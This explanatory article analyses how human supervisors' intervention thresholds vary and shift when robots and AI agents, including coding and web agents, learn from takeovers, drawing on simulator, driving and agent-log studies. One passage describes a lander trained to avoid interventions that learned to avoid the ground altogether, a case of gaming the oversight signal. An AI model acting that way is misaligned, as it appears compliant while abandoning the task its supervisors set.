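# Learning from human interventions when supervisors tolerate different amounts of error

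## What an intervention tells a learning system

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots and AI agents using records of when a human supervisor took over, halted the system or redirected it. The approach developed around self-driving cars and robot arms, and people now supervise software agents that write code or operate websites in much the same way. It assumes that an intervention marks bad behaviour. This is roughly true, but the record also depends on how much bad behaviour each supervisor tolerates before stepping in, which varies from person to person.

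A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital might have three supervisors, A, B and C, who take turns watching it over a camera. Each time it passes a person, a bed or a trolley, the pass has an error score between 0 (faultless) and 10 (collision). A steps in when the score goes above 3, B above 5 and C above 8. If the robot squeezes past a patient with a walking frame and the pass scores 6, A and B would stop it but C would not. The log would therefore record the same behaviour as "stopped" under A or B and "not stopped" under C.

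### How the record comes about

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, named the usual arrangement "human-gated" because the person decides who has control. They trained a car to weave between parked vehicles. Each round starts with the car driven by its policy, the rule that chooses its next action from what it observes. An expert watches and, when the car seems to be in an unsafe position, takes over by turning the steering wheel, brings the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. The computer adds the expert's actions during the recovery to the data from earlier rounds and trains a new policy on all of it for the next round. In the older DAgger method, a weighted coin toss at every time step could decide whose action the car executed, and Kelly and colleagues worried that people steer badly when they repeatedly lose control in this way. They define a "safe"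 state as one that the human expert judges safe.

In robot-gated learning, the system decides when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes the common version, in which engineers train several copies of the policy and the robot calls the human when the copies' proposed actions differ by more than a set amount. This saves the human a lot of attention. In the user study for *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), participants in the robot-gated condition played a card-matching game until a robot called them, while those in the human-gated condition had to watch all the robots continuously. Some products combine the two approaches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that users can interrupt at any time and that also stops by itself to ask questions. On complex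 tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

A robot-gated request reflects the system's own criterion for asking and gives no direct information about how much error the person would have accepted. The question of tolerance therefore arises with human-gated records.

### Three signals in one record

Kelly and colleagues trained only on the recoveries. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a human-gated log contains much more information, and they divided each episode into three kinds of data. They labelled the robot's actions "good enough" wherever the expert left it alone, even if the expert would have acted differently. They labelled the last steps before a takeover as bad; on their model car, these were the final 15 steps, or about three metres. The expert's actions after taking over became examples to imitate.

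The correction is the most informative of these signals, but its quality is limited by the person's skill. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that it is often easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has spotted a real problem, but hard braking is a poor response for the car to learn, because it should have avoided the situation earlier. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded people correcting a simulated robot arm and found that the corrections were worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of people, and worse than the actions of a well-trained reference policy.

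The timing of an intervention requires less effort from the supervisor but also gives the system less information, because it marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what the system should have done. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The hospital robot could likewise avoid interventions by never leaving its charging bay.

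Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that not intervening is also feedback, since a person who could have intervened and chose not to must have found the robot's actions good enough. What counts as good enough depends on the supervisor. If A lets a pass go, its score was 3 or lower, whereas a pass that C lets go could have scored anything up to 8. A stop by C is therefore strong evidence of a bad pass, while a stop by A is fairly weak evidence.

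### The threshold rule

In the simplest model, supervisor i steps in when the error score x is greater than their intervention threshold t_i. Spencer and colleagues built their simulated expert this way. It took control when the cost of the car's action rose above a fixed number and gave control back when the cost fell below it. They note that choosing that number amounts to choosing the size of the "good enough" region. They concede that no human has such a precise number in mind, though people behave somewhat as if they did.

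x should probably measure the robot's progress over a stretch of time, not the single action it has just taken. Teegavarapu and colleagues had 8 people supervise three simulated manipulation tasks, 24 runs in all, and compared the robot's action with the best available one by their Q-values (the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state). The comparison came out nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. Progress over time separated the cases much better, because people took over after the robot's prospects had levelled off or declined for a while. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, get a similar effect by adding up errors over a window of recent steps, say 30, and triggering an intervention when the total passes the threshold. A slow drift towards a wall can then trigger a takeover even if no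 single step looks bad, and one critical error can still trigger one immediately. Teegavarapu's pilot study was small, but its finding is a good reason to score the hospital robot on whole passes rather than on each turn of its wheels.

A hard cut-off is also too clean. On a pass close to the threshold, the same supervisor will step in on some days and not on others. Suppose that the supervisor perceives the score with a random error, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. The supervisor then steps in whenever x plus this error exceeds t_i, and the probability of that is

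P(step in) = Φ((x − t_i)/s)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For any number z, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It equals one half at z = 0, about 84% at z = 1 and about 2% at z = −2. So a supervisor facing a pass exactly at the threshold steps in half the time, and the probability climbs towards certainty as the pass gets worse. A small s makes the climb steep, and as s shrinks to zero the hard cut-off returns. With s set to 1, the hospital's supervisors would step in at these rates:

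| Error score of the pass | A (threshold 3) | B (threshold 5) | C (threshold 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 84% | 2% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |

Korkmaz and Bıyık use a model of this type, called a probit model. They replace the error score with the difference in Q-value between what the person would do and what the person expects the robot to do, and they replace the threshold with a constant, c. The expectation matters because a supervisor usually has to decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next move.

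The table gives the same rate, 84%, for a mild pass watched by A, a middling pass watched by B and a near-collision watched by C. The central difficulty is that a learner given only "stopped" or "not stopped" cannot tell a worse act from a stricter supervisor, because the formula uses only the difference between score and threshold. The learner can even rank behaviours in the wrong order. If A watches the passes that score 4 and C watches the passes that score 6, the better behaviour will be stopped often and the worse almost never. More data of the same kind will not help as long as A and C keep to their shifts and the log omits their names.

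### What goes into a threshold

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the timing of feedback as "a threshold on human tolerance for error". This description combines tolerance, the amount of error or risk that a person accepts, with other factors that an engineer would want to separate. When a person steps in also depends on the effort of doing so, their reaction time and whether they expect the system to recover by itself.

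Korkmaz and Bıyık use the constant c to represent the effort of intervening. If taking over is hard work, people will do it only when the robot is about to do something much worse than they would. If it takes no effort, they may do it all the time. A supervisor who has to walk down two floors to reach the hospital robot will let more errors pass than one with a stop button on the desk, even if both care equally about the patients.

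Reaction delay raises the apparent threshold because errors keep growing while the person reacts. While collecting their data, Zhu and colleagues saw the expert fail to respond in time on several occasions. On others, the expert saw the agent slowly going wrong but deliberately waited to see whether it would recover. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, found that people with more robotics experience stepped in later than novices when a robot ran into difficulty in a simulated tunnel. They attributed this to familiarity with the robot's behavior, which led people to give it more time to recover. Trust has a similar effect. In the experiments of *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), participants intervened less as their trust in the robot grew.

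Zhu and colleagues combine all of this into a single threshold, which is low for a focused expert and high for a distracted one. That is reasonable for working out how long before a takeover the trouble began, but a higher threshold does not necessarily mean a more lenient supervisor. Suppose that C's threshold of 8 consists of 5 points of tolerance and one point each for effort, delay and expected recovery. B sits next to the stop button and has very little trust in the robot, so B's threshold of 5 is all tolerance. B and C then accept the same amount of error. Real components may not add up this simply, but the example shows how two people with the same standards can leave quite different records.

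The stakes of a situation are best counted in the error score rather than in the threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a broken jar is a worse outcome, but their standards are the same in both cases. The trust experiments fit this reading because participants let the robot try to move plain bottles, which were low-risk, even when they trusted it little.

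Some interventions are not responses to an error. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their reasons. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. But 7% came from users who already had enough help to carry on alone, and another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code. A learner that assumes every interruption means the agent's error exceeded what the supervisor tolerates will count the last two groups as failures of the agent.

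### Tolerance and preference

A and C disagree about whether to stop the pass that scores 6, but both would rank it worse than a pass that scores 4 and better than one that scores 9. They share a ranking of behaviours and differ only in how much error they tolerate before stopping a pass.

Supervisors with different preferences rank the same actions differently. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people carry out web tasks together with an AI agent. Some participants who asked for toothpaste did not think to name a brand until they saw the agent acting against their wishes, and then they stepped in. Another shopper might have been happy with the agent's choice and stopped it from buying the brand that one of these participants preferred. Giving each shopper a separate threshold on a common error score cannot reproduce both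 shoppers' choices, because whichever brand has the higher score, one of them stops the lower-scoring purchase and allows the higher-scoring one.

In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said that they watched their coding agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly because the agent had strayed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Some of those agents had made plain mistakes. Others had presumably done something sensible that the developer did not want, and a record of the interruption alone doesn't show which happened. If supervisors differ only in how much error they tolerate, an engineer can try to recover one shared ranking from all their interventions and then decide separately how strict the system should be. If they differ in preference, no single ranking exists, and a model that assumes one will misinterpret some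 of their interventions however carefully it estimates their thresholds.

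## How much supervisors differ in when they step in

The hospital supervisors' thresholds of 3, 5 and 8 are invented for the example. Counting interventions alone can't show whether real supervisors differ that much, because the person who steps in most often may have had the worst robot to watch. The best-controlled studies therefore show everyone the same behaviour, but they are small. The larger datasets come from ordinary use, where each person supervises something different.

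### Twenty-seven people watching the same robot

Jiang and colleagues recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so every participant saw the same thing until they stepped in. The 27 participants, staff and PhD students from two Australian research institutions, each watched a tracked robot explore four simulated tunnels. When they believed it was in difficulty, they gave it a waypoint, a spot on the map to drive to, and the run ended. Each person produced one intervention time per tunnel, 108 in all.

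Jiang and colleagues then sorted the participants by self-reported experience into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experts. The novices stepped in significantly earlier than either of the other groups, but the robot did not explore significantly more ground after a novice's waypoint than it did when left alone.

The size of the difference is easiest to understand through sums of squares. A sum of squares measures variation by adding up squared distances from an average. In the intervention times, expertise accounts for a sum of 129,000, and the analysis leaves about 1.1 million unexplained. Partial eta squared, the effect size that Jiang and colleagues report, divides the first number by the two together:

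129,000 / (129,000 + 1,100,000) ≈ 0.10

Which tunnel people were watching (partial eta squared = 0.31) accounted for about four times as much variation as how experienced they were. One tunnel stood out because the robot had no serious trouble there until near the end, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a short new one. Only a few participants noticed, so a late intervention there may mean that the person missed the error, not that they tolerated it.

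These figures describe groups and tunnels, not individuals. Expertise, tunnel and the interaction between them explain about two fifths of the total variation. The remaining three fifths is the residual, and the analysis has no term for the person, so the residual mixes stable personal differences with noise. (The reported test statistics fit a residual of about 1.16 million better than the 1.10 million printed, but the share barely changes.)

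The published sums do not show whether some participants consistently stepped in earlier than others in the same group. There are 108 intervention times and 12 averages, one for each group in each tunnel, which leaves 96 degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for the residual. An analysis that treated each person separately would have split those 96 into 24 for differences between people in the same group and 72 for each person's variation from tunnel to tunnel. If the differences between people were large, the same participants would be early in every tunnel and others late in every tunnel, as stable thresholds predict. If they were small, someone who was early in one tunnel would be as likely as anyone else to be late in the next, and "supervisors differ" would mean little more than that timing is noisy.

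The missing term also weakens the result for expertise, because four times from one novice are not independent evidence about novices. If people are consistent from tunnel to tunnel, the reported p-value of 0.006 overstates the evidence that the groups differ.

The unexplained spread is large. If the analysis used seconds, as the plots do, the standard deviation within a group and tunnel is a little under two minutes, so two people with similar experience watching the same recording could easily step in two minutes apart.

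### Thresholds measured driver by driver

Research on driving comes closer to measuring a threshold for each person. In *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017) had 38 people follow another car in a simulator. They studied time headway, the number of seconds the following car needs to cover the gap to the car in front. At 100 km/h, a headway of two seconds is about 56 metres. Shorter headways are worse, so a higher threshold means a less tolerant driver, the reverse of the hospital's scale.

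In the main part of the experiment, the computer controlled the gap and participants could not brake. The gap started at 4 seconds and shrank by half a second at a time, with 20 seconds at each step, until the participant said "now". It then restarted just above that point and shrank by a tenth of a second at a time. Participants also did the reverse, starting at half a second and reporting when the growing gap no longer bothered them. Siebert and colleagues averaged the two turning points to get each person's threshold. Eighteen participants reported when the distance felt risky, and 20 reported when it stopped being comfortable. Everyone repeated the task at 50, 100 and 150 km/h.

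The average threshold ranged from 1.65 to 1.93 seconds, depending on the speed and the group, with standard deviations from 0.55 to 0.73 seconds. At 100 km/h, the risk group's average was about 54 metres, with a standard deviation of 15 metres. A driver one standard deviation stricter than average would want about 68 metres, while a driver one standard deviation more tolerant would accept 39.

Drivers who wanted a long headway at one speed also tended to want a long one at the others, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. If the three speeds count as repeated measurements of the same thing, with equal noise in each, the correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between drivers. Roughly four fifths of the variance then comes from those differences and one fifth from noise, which the tunnel analysis doesn't separate. The participants also drove the car themselves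 and chose their own gap, and the thresholds from these drives correlated with the earlier ones at between 0.58 and 0.91.

This is good evidence that people have their own thresholds for something, but it is weaker evidence about supervisors. All the measurements come from a single session. A driver who decides at the start that "risky" means "I would crash if that car braked hard" will probably give consistent answers throughout the session, but might use the word differently a month later. Saying "now" also takes no effort and has no consequences, unlike taking over, so the measure leaves out much of what goes into an intervention threshold. That may bring it closer to tolerance, but it makes it a poorer guide to how the same people would use a brake pedal. The participants were also young, with an average age of 24, and Siebert and colleagues warn that distances may feel more critical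 in a simulator than on a road.

On real roads, by contrast, the interventions are genuine but the situations differ. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. About 60% accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop, such as at a red light, so they were not obviously responses to an error. Some of the others may reflect the driver's preferences, since *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes that drivers sometimes take over briefly to adjust the car's behaviour to their liking and then hand control back.

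Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping and car following, and fitted a single braking rule to a subset of them. The rule predicted fairly well how drivers left out of the fitting braked, but they caution that this does not mean every driver follows the same rule. They then used the rule to study when drivers take over, and found that the car's assistance was more likely to disengage when the gap to the car ahead was closing faster, relative to its length, than the rule predicted for a human driver.

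That result describes drivers on average, and there are too few data to say much about individual drivers. The main analysis contains 308 disengagements in recordings from 182 drivers, on average fewer than two per driver, and five drivers supplied 75 of them. We can infer from a single takeover only that the situation was probably above the driver's threshold at that moment, so most of these drivers' thresholds could have almost any value. However, each clip has a driver identifier, so it might be possible to estimate thresholds for the few people who took over many times.

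Much of the takeover literature measures how people respond when the car asks them to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this work, describes a set of 1,143 takeovers in which the average response time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. It also reports that older drivers typically need longer than younger ones under the same conditions. These figures help estimate reaction delay, but they do not show when the driver would have stepped in without being asked.

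### Four groups of web-agent users

Each of the 20 people in Guo and colleagues' web-agent study completed 10 set tasks, such as searching for nutritionist jobs in Ohio, and 10 tasks of their own. Guo and colleagues summarised each person's behaviour with four numbers. Suppose that a task takes ten steps, and that the user takes over for steps 6 and 7 and then lets the agent finish. For that task the four numbers are:

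- **Frequency**, the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps: 1/10, or 0.1.
- **Intensity**, the user's steps divided by the agent's: 2/8, or 0.25.
- **Position**, the average place of the user's steps in the task, where 1 is the end: (0.6 + 0.7)/2, or 0.65.
- **Handback rate**, the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step: 1.

For each participant, Guo and colleagues calculated these numbers over all the tasks. They then used k-means clustering, which divides people into a preset number of groups so that each person is close to their group's average. With the number set to four, they obtained the following groups:

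| Group | How often they step in | When they step in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | They tend to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They sometimes hand control back |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently hand control back |

These are recognisable ways of working with an agent, but they don't show that supervisors come in four types. The procedure returns four groups from any data when the number is set to four, and here the groups average five people each. More importantly, none of the measures accounts for how badly the agent behaved. The agent worked on live websites, so even on the set tasks one user may have watched it search smoothly while another watched it click the wrong menu three times. The handback rate measures what people do after stepping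 in, so a takeover user and a collaborative user could have the same threshold for stepping in and differ only in whether they trust the agent to finish.

The groups had some value for predicting interventions. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene, leaving out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict. They trained one model on all the remaining users, then trained copies of it further on each of the three remaining groups. They compared the models using a timing score that rewards a prediction at exactly the right step and penalises earlier false alarms, more heavily the further they are from that step. The models for the hands-on and collaborative users predicted their own groups best, but the hands-on model predicted the takeover users better than their own model did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to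 a shortage of data, since the takeover group had only 11 intervention steps.

This comparison was between models for different groups. Beating a model tuned to the wrong group is easier than beating one trained on everybody, so the result shows that the groups behave differently but not how much an engineer would gain by separating them. The test set was also small, with 37 interventions in 251 steps. The best of the models trained on all the groups together caught 8 of the interventions.

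In a later trial, 16 people used an agent that asked for help when the model predicted an intervention, and their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those for the original agent. The original agent used no predictions at all, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of predicting interventions.

### Interruption rates in coding agents

The largest numbers come from software development. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. New users let the agent act without manual approval throughout about 20% of their sessions, as The Decoder reported, and this share rose with experience. Experienced users therefore look stricter if measured by how often they interrupt,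 but more lenient if measured by how often they let the agent act without manual approval.

The likely explanation is that the two groups supervised in different ways. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, and a user who refuses a bad action then has no need to interrupt it later. Once users switch approvals off, interrupting becomes their main way of stopping the agent, so they will do it more often even if their standards have not changed.

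An interruption rate is not a threshold, and a formula shows why. Leaving random variation aside, supervisor i's rate is

r_i = 1 − F_i(t_i)

Here F_i(t_i) is the share of the behaviour supervisor i watches that scores at or below their threshold, t_i. A supervisor's intervention rate depends on both the threshold and the behaviour they watch. Suppose B, whose threshold is 5, works nights in the hospital, when 5% of the robot's passes score above 5. B then moves to visiting hours, when the corridors are crowded and 9% of passes score above 5. B's intervention rate nearly doubles, although the threshold is still 5.

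The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a message from a novice typically set off about 5 actions by the agent, and a message from an expert about 12. A longer turn offers more opportunities to interrupt. If new users were the novices and experienced users the experts, the new users' 5 interruptions per 100 turns would be 1 per 100 actions, and the experienced users' 9 per 100 turns would be 0.75, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action.

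This is only an illustration, because one study counted sessions and the other had Claude rate the user's expertise at the task. The result also depends on which figures are used. After controlling for the kind of work, its value and several other factors, Anthropic found only 9% more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise, or about 40% more from bottom to top. With that smaller difference, the experienced users would still interrupt more per action.

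How we define an intervention makes an even bigger difference. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they objected in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. If we count only interruptions, a developer who lets the agent finish and then rejects everything looks very tolerant.

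How much users accept is also hard to interpret. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, developers kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that developers may have kept more because the agent did better work or because they checked it less carefully. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier research that rated people as better teachers of robots if they needed fewer interactions, since those people may be skilled or may have low standards.

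The Claude Code figures also describe a way of working that is no longer the default for most users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests and that manual review can become a habit. An approval given out of habit is weak evidence of how much error the person would accept. Interruption rates in more recent logs are likely to be different even if nobody's tolerance has changed.

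### How wide the differences are

Supervisors step in at different points, but how widely they differ is less certain. None of these studies shows that differences in tolerance are the main reason.

The best evidence of a difference between groups is that novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people in the tunnels. That result comes from one simulator study with five experts, which is not enough to conclude that experts are generally more tolerant. More experienced Claude Code users interrupted more, but this does not contradict the simulator result, because the simulator study measured the timing of a single intervention in a fixed scene, while the Claude Code data counted interruptions in work that users chose themselves.

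The strongest evidence that individuals differ comes from Siebert and colleagues' simulator. The drivers' thresholds varied substantially, with a standard deviation of about 28% to 43% of the average, and most of this variation was consistent within the session. But none of these studies measured the same person's threshold on two separate days. It is reasonable to guess that people who supervise robots or software agents differ in a similar way, but not to apply the same percentages to an error score with different units.

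An engineer who needs to know how much the supervisors on a particular team differ will have to measure it, for instance by showing them all the same recorded runs. Until then, the log should at least record who was supervising.

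## Why the same supervisor steps in sooner or later

An engineer can measure each supervisor's threshold for stepping in by showing them all the same recorded runs. The threshold is only useful if it still holds when they go back to work, and there is good reason to think it changes. People react differently to the same error depending on how well the robot has done so far, what it was doing just before and what else they have to attend to.

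### Stricter with the better robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes of the matching colour. Each participant supervised 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any moment to guide it to the right place. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. When it was going to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour or a spot outside the holes. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that its successes would earn them extra money, but it followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full payment.

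The arm also moved in one of three ways. "Legible" motion exaggerates its direction so that an onlooker can guess the target early, "predictable" motion takes a short, efficient path, and "illegible" motion starts towards holes the arm will not visit.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot more, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They found the reverse:

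| | Competent robot (75%) | Poor robot (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time before stepping in, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Time before stepping in, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Share of the path still to go, legible motion | 16% | 4% |
| Failures that the person did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that the person corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Although a second is a short time, people left the robot alone until it had almost arrived. The timing difference appeared only with legible and predictable motion, presumably because people could not tell early on where the arm was going when its motion was illegible. Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary.

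Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at any sign that it may fall short, but give a poor robot the "benefit of the doubt" and wait until it is clearly about to fail. Tiredness could also explain the later interventions, since people with the poor robot had far more correcting to do. But participants missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, and tiredness would be expected to have the opposite effect.

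The p-values overstate the evidence for the timing result because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the analysis treats 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent. If stable differences between people made up a fifth of the variation in timing, those corrections would carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. The results for missed and needless corrections don't have this problem, because that analysis uses one rate per person. They also persisted after participants had got used to the robot. With the first 32 attempts excluded, people missed 0.8% of the competent robot's failures and 8.2% of the poor robot's.

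These error rates can be converted into thresholds with the formula P(step in) = Φ((x − t)/s). Catching 97.2% of failures puts the threshold 1.91 standard deviations below the typical failure, because Φ(1.91) = 0.972. Correcting 9.8% of successes puts it 1.29 above the typical success. The same calculation for both robots gives:

| | Threshold below typical failure | Threshold above typical success | Distance from success to failure |
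|---|---|---|---|
| Competent robot | 1.91 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Poor robot | 1.21 | 2.05 | 3.26 |

The last column is nearly the same for both robots, so the two groups were about equally good at telling failures from successes. But the threshold for stepping in was about 0.7 standard deviations lower for the competent robot. In the hospital, where s is 1, a shift of that size would lower B's threshold from 5 to 4.3. B would then stop 76% of the passes that score 5, instead of half.

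This is a rough calculation from group averages. The standard deviation of the needless corrections with the competent robot was 17%, well above their average of 9.8%, so a few people probably made most of them. (The numbers of corrections in the timing analysis, 539 for the competent robot and 1,411 for the poor one, also differ by about a tenth from what the error rates imply.)

Each participant saw only one kind of robot, so the study compares different people rather than following anyone as their robot improved. We can still reasonably expect a supervisor's threshold to fall as training improves the robot, which would distort the intervention rate, the usual measure of progress. If training halves the share of passes scoring above 5, from 20% to 10%, but B's threshold drops from 5 to 4.3, a level that 14% of passes still exceed, then B's intervention rate falls only to 14% and the robot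 appears to have improved less than it has. A log that combines early and late rounds would also mix two different thresholds under the same supervisor's name.

### What in the motion prompts a correction

The robot's record is only one influence, because people also watch how it moves. In a 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues used a larger set of recordings of the same task, with 120 people, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. They trained a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, to predict, for each moment of an attempt, the probability that the person has stepped in by then.

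The network received seven measurements of the arm's motion. Several compared the motion with what an onlooker might expect, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal and how far it was from the next point on a smooth path there. Others measured how steadily the arm moved, how clearly its motion indicated its target, how far it still had to go and how efficient its path was. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same network on efficiency alone, which much earlier work treats as what people respond to.

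The network with seven measurements was better at predicting whether and when people would step in, especially once the data included late corrections. No single measurement accounted for the gain. Removing efficiency made the predictions worse at most stages, while removing the distance to the goal generally improved them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to several aspects of the motion and to its history, not just to the present moment. The comparison supports the claim about several aspects but is weaker evidence about history, because both versions of the network could read the whole sequence. The seven measurements also don't describe how the arm did in earlier attempts, so the network could not use the robot's record to explain why two people treated the same motion differently.

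The time of a correction can also help the robot work out what the person wants. Wang and colleagues applied Bayes' rule, treating all possible goals as equally likely beforehand:

P(goal | time, path) ∝ P(time | goal, path)

A goal is likely if someone with that goal would have stepped in at about the time this person did. If the person grabs the arm just after it passes the blue hole, that hole becomes more likely to be the goal than one the arm is still approaching.

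Wang and colleagues estimated the goal by combining the timing of a correction with where the person first took hold of the gripper and the direction in which they began to move it. For corrections made before the last tenth of the path, the combination gave a better estimate than timing alone or position and direction alone. When they included later corrections, the combination did worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the estimate included where the person let go, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

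The timing of an intervention is most useful when people step in early. People let the poorly performing robot get almost to the end of its path before correcting it, so timing is probably least informative about the goal when the robot needs the most correction.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

A threshold can also appear to move because the error score measures the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital robot is waiting behind a parked trolley. Waiting is sensible at every moment, but after 30 seconds the supervisor takes over. If the score covers only the current action, the supervisor seems to have tolerated the wait and then become stricter. A score that covers progress over the last 30 seconds explains the takeover without any change in the threshold.

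Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model of this kind from their pilot study of 8 people, who had tended to take over when progress stalled. The model uses the value V of a situation, which is the total future reward that a well-trained robot could expect from there. In these tasks the reward came only with success, so V rises as the robot gets closer to finishing. The model looks back k steps and checks whether V has risen by at least δ:

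P(step in) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

They chose k and δ by trying many combinations on the human data, and based the probabilities α and β on how often people had actually intervened. They then tested the model on data they had held back:

| Model of when people step in | Share of predicted interventions that were real (precision) | Share of real interventions that it predicted (recall) |
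|---|---|---|
| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| How bad the current action is | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model is clearly the best of these, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Judging from the random model's precision, people intervened in about 8.4% of steps. To reach the precision and recall in the table, the progress model must have predicted an intervention in about 29% of steps, and more than four fifths of those predictions were wrong.

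A simulated supervisor can still be useful if it leads researchers to the right training method. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and ranked the methods by how often the finished robot succeeded. When the progress model replaced the people, the ranking was the same (rank correlation 1.0). The ranking changed when the simulated supervisor instead responded to bad actions or intervened at random.

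Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck. However, the human ranking comes from four people, and a few more participants could have reversed the order of two methods with similar results. Three of the six methods were also closely related, as two were simplified versions of the researchers' own method.

The finding about progress may partly reflect the set-up. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or "making insufficient progress". If the instructions used similar words, participants may have watched for stalls because they were told to. The model also uses one k and one δ for everybody, so it describes a typical supervisor rather than the differences between supervisors. It could be extended by giving each person their own δ, with a lower value for someone who tolerates slow progress.

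Other robot studies suggest the same. When Jiang and colleagues asked people why they had sent the tunnel robot a waypoint, novices, who stepped in earliest, mentioned stalling, nearby obstacles and the robot returning to areas it had already covered. Engineers use similar signs to trigger alarms. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with a fixed rule that calls the operator when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

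The distance to the goal did not help predict corrections of the shape-sorting arm, but this need not count against this account. The arm followed a smooth path planned in advance and was not designed to get stuck, so people had few stalls to react to. They had to notice that it was going to the wrong place.

Supervisors of coding agents are often in the same position, because an agent can work quickly on something that nobody asked for. Developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* intervened mainly because the agent had strayed, but some had also intervened because it was using too much time or money. Of those, 63% wanted the agent to check in when it exceeded the time or computing they had expected. An engineer could treat straying as a lack of progress towards the user's goal, but measuring that progress requires knowing the goal, which is often what the system is trying to learn.

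### Does trust make people wait?

*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes the usual expectation that people intervene less as they come to trust a robot. According to the paper, a trusting supervisor may not watch, or may see something odd but assume that the robot knows better.

The best experimental support comes from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which people and a robot cleared a table together. The robot earned the team 3 points for moving a wine glass safely and cost it 9 for breaking it, while a person who stepped in and moved the glass scored nothing. Someone trying to maximise the score should therefore let the robot take the glass only if they think it will succeed more than three times out of four:

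3p − 9(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.75

In an online experiment with 201 people, one version of a robot moved a glass first. Another version moved plastic bottles first, which carried no penalty if dropped, and the glass last. Participants stepped in to save the glass 31% less often with the second version. When 20 people did the task with a real robot, they stepped in 71% less often with that version. The robot always succeeded, so a good record made people more willing to leave it alone.

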